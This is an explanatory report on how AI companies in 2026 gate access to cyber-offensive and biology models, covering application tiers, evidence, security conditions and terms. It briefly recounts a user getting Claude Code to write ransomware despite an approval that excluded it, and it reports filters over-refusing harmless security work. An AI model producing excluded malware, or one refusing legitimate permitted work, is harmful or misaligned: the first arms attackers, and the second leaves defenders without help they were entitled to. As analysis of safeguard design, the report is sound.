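# Applying for access to dangerous AI capabilities: review, limited places, refusals and appeals

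## What is gated access, and why does it need an application process?

Gated access means making an AI model, or some of its abilities, available only to users the provider has approved. In 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic adopted it for models skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws and for models that can assist professional biology. A few organisations receive an invitation, and everyone else has to apply.

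AppSec Santa (2026), a one-person newsletter on software security, described how its author came to apply for access. In May 2026 the author was studying a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, which had hijacked a release of a tool for the password manager Bitwarden. On each machine it reached, the worm searched for live login tokens belonging to AI coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The author asked Claude Code which files the worm's installation script searched, how it encoded the stolen data and where it sent the data. A filter blocked the request, and the author instead saw a notice that cited Anthropic's usage policy and linked to the company's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the filter for security professionals. The author applied at noon, citing published analyses of the worm, and was approved by 3:27 that afternoon. Claude Code then gave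 a full technical answer to the same question.

Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, reported the same kind of notice in April, after asking Claude Code for interesting patterns in new settings of the version-control program git. Approval took a few days. Both writers were approved, so their accounts don't show how often Anthropic rejects applicants. In October 2026, Anthropic still warned that its filters might interrupt malware analysis and told professionals who were blocked to apply.

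### Why a filter cannot decide alone

Malware analysis is a dual-use capability, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. Someone writing a rule to detect the worm needs the same explanation as someone writing its successor. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a plainer example, a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from a developer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to break into somebody else's system. The same problem arises in biology. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported the launch of a model for drug researchers alongside scientists' warnings that AI trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

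The filter that stopped the worm question is a safeguard classifier, an automated system that scans requests and blocks or reroutes the risky ones. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted what its classifiers blocked into two categories. "Prohibited use" is work with little or no legitimate defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, and an ordinary application to the program does not unlock it. "High-risk dual use" is work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, and applications are for access to this category.

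A classifier works from the text of a request, but telling a defender from an attacker depends on who is asking, whether they own the system or have permission to test it, and what work they have done before. A user could include these details in the prompt, but an attacker could make them up. An application process collects them in a form that someone can check.

Where no such process exists, defenders have to put up with the filter's mistakes. SC Media reported that in April 2026 users filed more than 30 complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub about Claude Code rejecting seemingly harmless material, including exercises for a cybersecurity lab. Some said the filter had failed to recognise an exemption Anthropic had already granted them. These complaints are weak evidence of how often the filter errs, but in August Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)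 reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies.

Classifiers have improved since. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, reported around 60% fewer interventions in an average Claude Code session. Part of that drop came from a policy change, as the company had begun to let the general public use Claude Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities. It still sent requests to write exploits or carry out penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) to a less capable model. A more accurate classifier will flag fewer harmless requests, but it cannot distinguish an honest tester from a criminal when both would word a request identically.

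### Withhold, filter or approve

A developer with such a model can withhold it, release it to everyone with filters on, or relax the filters for people it has approved. Anthropic has done all three within one family of models. In April 2026, it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and only a limited group of companies and software maintainers received it, for defensive work. Claude Fable 5 then opened the model to the public but blocked dual-use security work, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were a single model under two names, the first with strict safeguards for everyone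 and the second with looser ones for vetted users.

Withholding a model keeps its capabilities from attackers only for a while. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, and OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong security skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Defenders who had no access in the meantime will then face better-equipped attackers before they have repaired their own systems. Releasing the model with filters gives the public its other benefits, but the filters also block some defensive work, as the complaints describe. Relaxing the filters for approved users reduces this problem, but the company must then decide whom to approve.

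That choice produces an access tier, a level of approval that sets which safeguards the provider relaxes, for whom and under what conditions. Tiers can differ in the model they offer as well as in its filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters removed, because its training led it to decline the rest. A version that OpenAI had trained for security work completed 95.0%. Approval therefore helps little with such requests unless it includes access to a different model.

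These choices can serve a broader strategy called differential access, which shapes who gets a capability so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It has three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, or a wide range of defenders, with encouragement such as early access or subsidies | Little oversight of misuse |
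| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities | Defenders who pass checks, often in tiers | Administrative burden, and a wider gap between rich and poor defenders |
| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities | A select few, under strict vetting and continuous monitoring | Most defenders go without, and are unprepared if an adversary steals or builds the same thing |

The choice among the three approaches depends on the model, how securely an organisation can handle the tool, and how many other people rely on what the organisation protects. Some defenders can still benefit under Deny by Default, unlike when a model is simply withheld. Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, and the verification programs that followed are forms of Manage Access. A filter with no exemptions is none of the three, because it hinders both defenders and attackers. Application forms matter most under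 Manage Access, because few people need permission under Promote Access, and a developer can pick a handful of partners itself under Deny by Default.

Some defenders don't need direct access. Anthropic argued in August that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model, and much lower when a product provides only a finished result, such as a patch for a vulnerability. Such products could shorten the queue of applicants considerably. They would not have helped the newsletter's author, who needed to question a model about a worm only weeks old.

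Reviewers choosing among applicants can make two kinds of error: a wrongful approval, which gives access to someone who will misuse it, and a wrongful refusal, which denies it to someone with a legitimate need who would have used it properly. If the worm's creator had applied posing as a security newsletter, the approval at 3:27 would have been wrongful. If Anthropic had turned the real analyst away, that would have been a wrongful refusal. A classifier's block on a single request is neither, because nobody has judged the person at that point.

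### Four tasks inside one application

Companies and reporters tend to call this whole process verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach in April as shifting from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. The word covers four separate tasks, and an applicant can pass one while failing another.

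Confirming identity means checking that applicants are the person or organisation they claim to be. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026, revised October 6), individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations supply a legal name, an address and a registration number. These checks tie an account to someone the company can later hold responsible, but they don't show what the applicant intends, since a criminal can hold a valid passport.

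Judging legitimate need is harder because it requires an opinion about the applicant's work. Anthropic asks applicants to describe what they do and how they will use the model. The newsletter's author, a successful applicant, inferred from the early approvals that approval depended on public work under a specific organisation's name, but this is not a published standard.

The applicant's own security is a third matter. If a criminal steals an honest hospital's password, the criminal gets the same access as a wrongful approval would give. For its most basic tier, as of October 6, Anthropic wanted organisations to attest that they used multi-factor authentication (a login that takes more than a password) and replaced their API keys (the codes through which software reaches the model) at least every seven days. An attestation is an applicant's signed statement that a condition is met, and somebody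 still has to check whether it is true.

Monitoring begins once access is enabled. It depends on records, so it conflicts with zero data retention, under which the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form as of April 2026, barred organisations with that arrangement; the October rules required data retention but allowed some exemptions. Helton's experience shows why the stage after approval matters. The approval covered dual-use work and expressly excluded ransomware, yet Helton then got Claude Code to write ransomware. No check on identity or need could have prevented that, since Helton was a genuine security professional. Preventing it required enforcing the limit during use, which did not happen in April.

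Helton compares the program with banks' "know your customer" duties, which already separate checks in a similar way. A bank confirms a customer's identity before opening an account, learns the customer's normal activity so that it can spot anything unusual, and reviews riskier customers more closely. Separating the checks is useful for AI companies too, because an applicant who learns only that "verification" failed cannot tell which problem to fix. A mismatched registration number takes a day to correct, weak account security may take a month, and a missing track record may take years.

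### The programs of 2026

OpenAI's first program arrived in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, Fortune (2026) reported, and described its safeguards as precautionary. Other programs followed within months:

- February 5: OpenAI begins a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 14 OpenAI adds further tiers and a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber.
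- April 7: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing.
- April 16: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automatic blocks on risky security requests, as described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, and opens the Cyber Verification Program beside it. A version with three tiers replaces the original on October 6.
- April 16: OpenAI offers a biology model to approved organisations in the United States, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), and extends the offer worldwide on September 11.
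- August 10: OpenAI expands Daybreak, its program for security defenders, with two tiers named Blue and Red.
- August 27: Anthropic reports the first participants in an access program for life scientists, which it is setting up with the US government. In September it uses the name Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Four tests of an access process

It helps to judge an access process on fairness, speed, safety and how widely it reaches defenders, because it can do well on one and badly on another.

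Fairness means that applicants who pose the same risk and have the same need get the same answer, for reasons related to risk and need. It also requires a way to correct mistaken decisions.

Speed, the time from application to working access, matters more for some work than for others. A laboratory planning a year of experiments can wait a few weeks, but an analyst dealing with a live worm needs an answer that day. Speed also matters more generally, because Anthropic said it restricted Mythos to give defenders time to repair software before others had similar models, and every week an applicant waits leaves less time for those repairs.

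Safety depends on how often the process approves the wrong person, and on how much harm that person, or someone who steals an approved account, could do before anyone noticed. A program with careful entry checks and weak monitoring may be less safe than one with looser checks and strong monitoring.

Reach is the share of defenders needing a capability who have access to it. A defender is anyone who protects systems or people from attack or disease, such as a member of a hospital's security team, a volunteer who maintains free software or a vaccine researcher. Counting approvals does not measure reach, because it leaves out people who never applied because they hadn't heard of the program or assumed they would be rejected. The newsletter describes published write-ups, credited discoveries of vulnerabilities, conference talks, or a firm with customers as persuasive evidence. Someone who has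 kept a hospital's network running for ten years may have none of these.

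## How do AI companies decide who gets offensive-security models?

Anthropic and OpenAI both verify an applicant's identity, ask about their work, set conditions on account security and reserve the final decision. They differ most in the proof they ask for. Anthropic publishes a list of the documents it accepts from penetration testers, while OpenAI names the factors it weighs and requests further information as it reviews each case.

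The two processes are easier to compare with an invented applicant, a company that four penetration testers founded two years ago. Its website describes its services, and two of the founders hold the OSCP, a certificate earned in a practical hacking exam. Regional businesses hire the firm to attack their systems and report what it finds. The firm has never published a vulnerability under its own name. It wants a model that will write working exploits so that it can show clients which flaws an attacker could use.

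### Anthropic's three tiers

Some security companies advertised their admission to the Cyber Verification Program while it still had a single level of access. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported in August that Anthropic had accepted ArmorCode, and Cycode announced its own admission on its website. At the time, the program covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The October revision added the more capable Mythos models to every tier.

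Anthropic separates the tiers by the work they permit:

- Defense Access is for running security operations, responding to incidents, analysing malware and confirming that a reported vulnerability is real. Organisations and individuals can both apply.
- Red Team Access is for authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and building offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and Anthropic intends it for testing firms and for in-house red teams, the employees who attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses.
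- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants, again only organisations, must show that they have permission to test such systems and describe what they cannot do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access; operating a power grid, for example, does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, the invitation-only program from April, did not have to repeat that review for current models. In an earlier October version of the rules, Anthropic said it would move them into Specialized Access automatically.

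Anthropic accepts Red Team applications only from organisations on its Enterprise plan or on Claude Console, the service through which developers connect their own software to its models. If the four testers share a Team subscription, they can get Defense Access at most. An owner or administrator must apply from the account the firm will use, because approval does not carry over to its other accounts.

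No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request that states a malicious purpose. Anthropic lists no exception for testers whom businesses hire to find out whether a website would survive a flood of traffic.

### What the testers must prove

Defense Access asks for the least evidence: an identity check, a description of the security work and, from organisations, a basic security attestation. For Red Team Access, Anthropic sets out different evidence for four kinds of applicant:

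- An in-house red team proves that its organisation has a security program. It can use the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report, a current outside audit (an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report), or a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, that has run for at least 12 months. The team also gives its name, lead and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it supplies certified testers, public work or a redacted test report. Operators of critical infrastructure add their listing in a sector registry.
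- A government red team provides the same information about itself and its tests, but does not have to prove a wider security program.
- An established testing firm needs only one item, in its own name. It can be authorised to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or have a recent credit there for finding one. Full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
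- A smaller testing firm with none of these needs four things: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months.

The invented firm belongs in the last group and meets all four conditions, but it would no longer qualify if one of its two certified testers resigned before it applied.

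One recent CVE credit would spare the firm that whole list. A credit shows that the firm found a flaw and that somebody recorded it, which is good evidence of skill but weaker evidence that the firm attacks only systems it has permission to attack. Credits may also become easier to earn as models improve. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 vulnerabilities in one operating system's kernel that could give an attacker greater control of a machine.

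Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a link to a public registry or a certificate issuer's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Applicants with complete evidence may still be refused, since Anthropic warns that matching one of its descriptions "doesn't guarantee approval".

Anthropic's earlier October text gave more detail on why an organisation might not get access. It listed five considerations: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic could confirm the organisation's identity and activities, the environment it operates in, whom the work ultimately serves, and the tier requested. The environment consideration included the risk that somebody could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access. When considering whom the work serves, Anthropic was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence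 or law enforcement customers.

The later text omits this explanation. It gives government red teams a separate route but doesn't state whether having government customers still counts against a private firm. If the four testers worked mostly for police forces, they could meet every published condition and have no way to know whether their client list was the problem.

### Security controls and stored data

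The security conditions become stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of API keys are enough until December 15, 2026. From that date, Anthropic will require a login method that resists phishing and stop accepting long-lived keys. It suggests replacing those keys with Workload Identity Federation. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* explains that a customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already uses and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent key to steal.

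Red Team applicants must already have phishing-resistant login. They also attest that staff use devices the organisation controls and accounts on its own domain, that the network restricts outgoing connections, and that staff have had background checks. Specialized Access also requires single sign-on, which lets an organisation manage all its logins in one place, and managed devices with malware protection.

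Under these conditions, the firm's four people might have to replace their personal laptops and pay for checks on one another. The firm may also have to give up API keys entirely. Anthropic mentions replacing keys weekly in its application checklist for Red Team Access, but tells customers to turn them off in its setup instructions.

Anthropic's exemption from data retention covers only organisations that already have one for the Fable or Mythos models, and only their internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Retention could be a problem for a small security-testing firm, because its prompts may describe unfixed vulnerabilities in a client's systems and its contract may restrict where that information goes.

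### A second approval for client work

Approval for any tier covers only security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and bug bounty research that it does independently. Red Team Access alone would therefore permit almost none of the invented firm's paid work.

To serve clients, the firm needs a separate approval, which it can request only after joining the program. Anthropic would class its business as a managed service, in which the firm's own staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A client may read a report on an exploit but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. In the application, the firm explains how the service runs and what clients receive, and names a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility. Each service needs its own approval, so a firm that sells both website testing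 and malware analysis may have to apply twice.

Anthropic is more cautious about products built on the model. It accepts applications for constrained products, which customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output, but only for defensive work and with data retention on. Products that let customers prompt the model are not yet eligible. Under the earlier October text, constrained products were also ineligible and companies could only express interest, so a vendor relying on that version would wrongly think it could not apply.

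A firm that serves clients without this approval breaks the program's terms and can lose its access. Its clients can't apply on its behalf, because Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply.

### How OpenAI arrived at Blue and Red

OpenAI's program has changed several times. When it began in February, it offered automated identity checks to individuals and more permissive models to a limited set of organisations. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and argued that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

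By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared their responses to the same requests. One was for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused, while the version for approved defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. The defenders' version refused the next request, which was to run the exploit against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built the attack and demonstrated it on a test server.

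The live test is the invented firm's daily work, but access to models that would do it remained limited. CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. On August 10, OpenAI reorganised its access levels into Daybreak Blue, for most defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks, and launched GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. In OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, so even approved users of the earlier model had met many refusals.

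### Applying to Daybreak

Under OpenAI's current rules, individuals and organisations apply for access through separate routes. The rules are on help pages without fixed dates, which OpenAI updated after releasing GPT-6 Cyber on November 5.

An individual can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions for Red. The applicant must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available and have an eligible paid plan. They must then turn on Advanced Account Security, an OpenAI setting that requires two secure ways to sign in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to the website. A passkey (a login credential that replaces a password) saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement, because the passkey must stay on the physical key, where nobody can copy it. The applicant can begin identity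 verification only after completing these steps.

OpenAI first said the hardware-key rule would start on September 1, but its help pages gave existing users until October 1. When someone registers a new key, OpenAI uses signed information from the device to check its model, and a user who later removes their only qualifying key can lose access. So a criminal with a stolen password would still be locked out. In May, OpenAI let organisations attest instead that their own login systems resisted phishing. This made an individual's security easier to verify than an organisation's.

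An organisation applies through an owner of its workspace or API account. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, an identity-checking company, may ask for proof that the business is genuine before OpenAI does its own checks of eligibility and suitability. For Red, the owner has to contact an OpenAI account representative, and an approved organisation must enforce single sign-on.

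OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for enterprises, requires complete and accurate answers and a willingness to provide more information before and after approval. It first asks whether the applicant is a government body or works on behalf of one. OpenAI considers identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee access. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not publish a list of accepted evidence, and it does not explain how much each factor counts.

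### Which models each tier unlocks

Approval for Daybreak relaxes the safeguards on some models and not on others. The newest general-purpose models need Red.

| Model | Without Daybreak | With Blue | With Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
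| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Astra's abilities probably explain much of this. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed the model after it reached a critical level of hacking ability in safety tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted access to some of those abilities when it released the model. OpenAI says it is working to offer Blue users Astra with fewer refusals.

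Anthropic, by contrast, lets an independent researcher with its Defense Access use the latest Mythos model for malware analysis, with safeguards adjusted for that work. Under OpenAI's Blue, the same researcher must choose between an older model that refuses less and a newer one with standard safeguards. OpenAI's approach limits what a wrongly approved user can reach, because Blue users never get its strongest models with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic's approach gives ordinary defenders a better tool, but it relies more on filters that can distinguish defensive from offensive work within a single model.

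Access to GPT-6 Cyber requires one more approval. OpenAI announced the model on November 5 in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, at first for a limited number of Red customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, OpenAI credited the model with finding at least 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and producing working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

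An organisation with Red must get approval for this model by name, and OpenAI must verify its security setup. By default, the model accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off after approval, so an administrator must turn it on for the right people or project.

OpenAI's Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. Projects that already have zero data retention generally need another arrangement, which OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

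OpenAI's use of the data it keeps caused a dispute in the autumn. The company told Blue members that from the end of November it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even for users who had chosen not to share data. Some members feared that their sessions would help train competitors to their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

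### The four testers at OpenAI

The hypothetical firm can apply for Blue, pass the business check and get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. That would help it review its own code or study malware, but Blue is not meant for penetration testing. The firm needs Red for that, and Red requires an account representative, which a firm this small may not have.

Even if it gets Red, it can't use the model for clients, because OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". The rules permit tests on systems that somebody else owns if the tester has explicit authorisation, but a commercial service doesn't count as internal work just because the client has given permission.

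OpenAI sends such firms to its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can use Blue or Red in products and client engagements, but access to the model stays with the partner. That would suit the four testers well. The announcement sets no minimum size, but the 16 partners it names include Accenture, IBM, Cisco and every Big Four accounting firm except Deloitte. The security specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps are the closest to the invented firm.

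To join, a firm submits an interest form, and OpenAI contacts it if its work is "a good fit". Anthropic publishes a route to access for client work, though it is demanding and requires two approvals. For OpenAI, the firm can prepare its identity documents and security settings, but it cannot tell from the published rules whether four people with two certificates have a realistic chance.

Both companies also review customers who buy their models through another provider. Anthropic decides who gets relaxed safeguards on Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Amazon's cloud services, and OpenAI must approve Daybreak users on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's program normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Bedrock does not yet support, so for now Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have an exemption from data retention.

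### The two programs side by side

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (October 6, 2026) | OpenAI's Daybreak (help pages updated after November 5, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant types | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for all three tiers | Individuals for Blue; organisations and governments for Blue or Red |
| Proof required | Identity or business check and a description of the work; for Red Team Access, listed evidence for each kind of applicant | Identity or business check and information about the work; for individuals, a qualifying hardware key |
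| Published criteria | Detailed for Red Team Access, brief for Defense and Specialized Access | Detailed for an individual's account security; general factors for everything else |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service or product | Not allowed under ordinary approval; separate partner program |
| Discretion kept by the company | Can refuse an applicant with all the listed evidence; can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation | Decides how to weigh its factors; approves GPT-6 Cyber separately |

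### Which criteria an outsider could check

Reviewers can check several of Anthropic's requirements against public records: a company's registration and age, a CVE credit, membership of FIRST, or an accreditation. Two reviewers using the same register should reach the same answer, and a rejected applicant could use it to show that the reviewers had made a mistake. Certificates are almost as verifiable if the issuer has a directory.

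Other requirements need a reviewer to judge whether a website describes a real testing business and whether a redacted report shows competent, authorised work. Redaction protects the client but can remove the details the reviewer needs to confirm that the client exists. An established firm can satisfy Anthropic's list with one entry in a public register, while the four testers depend partly on how a reviewer interprets their paperwork.

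OpenAI's individual route comes closest to the objective criteria it promised in April, because questions about age, subscription, region and hardware key have definite answers. Its decisions about Red do not meet that standard, because OpenAI cannot look up whether four penetration testers strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem.

Attestations are the hardest to verify from outside. Anthropic's Console enforces some of the security conditions by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply, but no setting can show that a tester passed a background check. Reviewers also rely largely on the applicant's word that a system's owner has permitted a test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that they get permission before every test, and OpenAI makes its users responsible for having it. A client reference may help a reviewer confirm one past job, but neither company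 describes contacting the system's owner before later jobs.

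## How do AI companies decide who gets biology models?

OpenAI takes biology applications from organisations and university labs, and Anthropic offers its strongest biology model to "vetted organizations". Much of the review therefore concerns whether the applicant's employer is genuine, how it supervises its staff and who is accountable for misuse. Neither company offers independent biologists a route comparable to Anthropic's cyber program. Independent security researchers with a paid Claude subscription can apply to that program, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

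Both companies worked this way before launching their 2026 programs. In 2025 Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, their information security and their compliance with its policies. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open only to select institutions with an existing service agreement, and they had to ask their account representative for an application. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocked anything associated with weapons.

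### OpenAI's four routes

OpenAI now separates access to its general-purpose models from access to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models it built for life-science research.

| Route | Who can apply | What approval provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations whose biology work fits their mission | General-purpose models for biology work | Excludes OpenAI's most capable biology models |
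| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Specialised models, in one of two tiers | Internal work only; API access needs separate approval |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Labs at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, with some free seats | No API access |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Research teams, public bodies, nonprofits and companies worldwide | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API | Defensive projects with a clear public benefit |

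OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for the GPT-Rosalind research preview, gives three principles for judging an organisation:

- Beneficial use: it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, such as advancing medicine or strengthening biodefence.
- Strong governance and safety oversight: it has a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person accountable for safety.
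- Controlled access and security: it gives access only to people with an approved need, removes that access promptly when the need ends, and protects its systems from intruders.

The person submitting the form must also pass a government ID check and provide basic information about the business. An outsider could verify some of the requirements, such as whether the organisation has appointed a safety lead. "Clear public benefit" is harder to judge. A company that designs enzymes for laundry detergent does legitimate biology but can't tell from the form whether OpenAI would approve it. A refusal does not necessarily mean that an applicant failed one of the principles, because OpenAI describes the preview as a limited release and tells rejected organisations that they may be eligible later.

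By November, OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, Discovery and the higher Research tier, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses an existing model, Rosalind 5.5, with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than Research. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for, and moving up from Discovery requires another review.

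Anyone authorised to represent an organisation can apply for access on its behalf. After OpenAI's review, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation, and then someone must turn the model on for the approved users. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research stays off by default for the first two weeks. A scientist may therefore hear that their institution has been approved but not see the model in the menu.

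The Academic Plan is for labs at universities that have no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. The lab's principal investigator (the scientist who runs it) or a designated lead applies. Approval covers only that lab, so a neighbouring lab at the same university needs its own. A university lab in Kenya can't use the plan and would need a business agreement or, if its work is defensive, a place in the Biodefense Program.

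That program is closer to a research grant. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered sponsored access to developers of tools for detecting, preventing and responding to outbreaks. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen synthetic DNA orders so suppliers can catch dangerous ones. OpenAI also opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners, and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development.

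Applicants describe their team, plan, budget and security controls, and explain how they will share their results. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* prioritizes projects with a clear plan for distributing their work as widely as possible. This criterion suits a model of how an epidemic spreads but is awkward for a DNA-screening tool, because publishing how the tool works could help someone evade it. OpenAI reviews proposals as they arrive and does not give detailed feedback on those it rejects, though applicants may submit a revised version.

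### What an approved laboratory agrees to

The fullest published terms are in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the general-purpose models. An applicant must prove its identity, affiliation and authority to apply. An approved organisation may use the program only for the activities described in its application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching and quality assurance. A lab approved for vaccine work would have to tell OpenAI if it later moved into toxin research.

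The form also asks the organisation to attest to internal controls, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks "where appropriate". The organisation must name someone to oversee use of the program and watch for insider threats. A university can give this job to its compliance office, but in a three-person start-up, whoever does it will probably also be one of the main users.

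Four of the terms put much of the risk on the applicant:

- Notice: the organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms.
- Accuracy: a false answer, or a failure to report that an answer has changed, is a material breach of the organisation's whole agreement with OpenAI, not only of the biology terms.
- Suspension: OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. It may also demand more documents or add conditions.
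- Indemnity: the organisation pays the costs if a third party brings a claim over use of its credentials that broke the terms. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this.

The notice requirement is reasonable, because a stolen account becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open, and OpenAI can shut it down faster than the lab can investigate. The indemnity is harder to justify for small applicants. It covers "any use" of the credentials in violation of the terms, which could include use by a thief. A large drug company can insure against that, but a small nonprofit may decide not to apply. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version online, which an organisation accepts by continuing to use the program.

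The terms don't provide a way to contest a suspension. OpenAI needs to be able to cut off an account at once if someone may be using it to build a weapon, but it could still promise to review the decision afterwards.

### Anthropic's program opens to applicants

*Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only and limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic had not published eligibility criteria, given a date for wider applications or named the US government agency that helped it develop the program.

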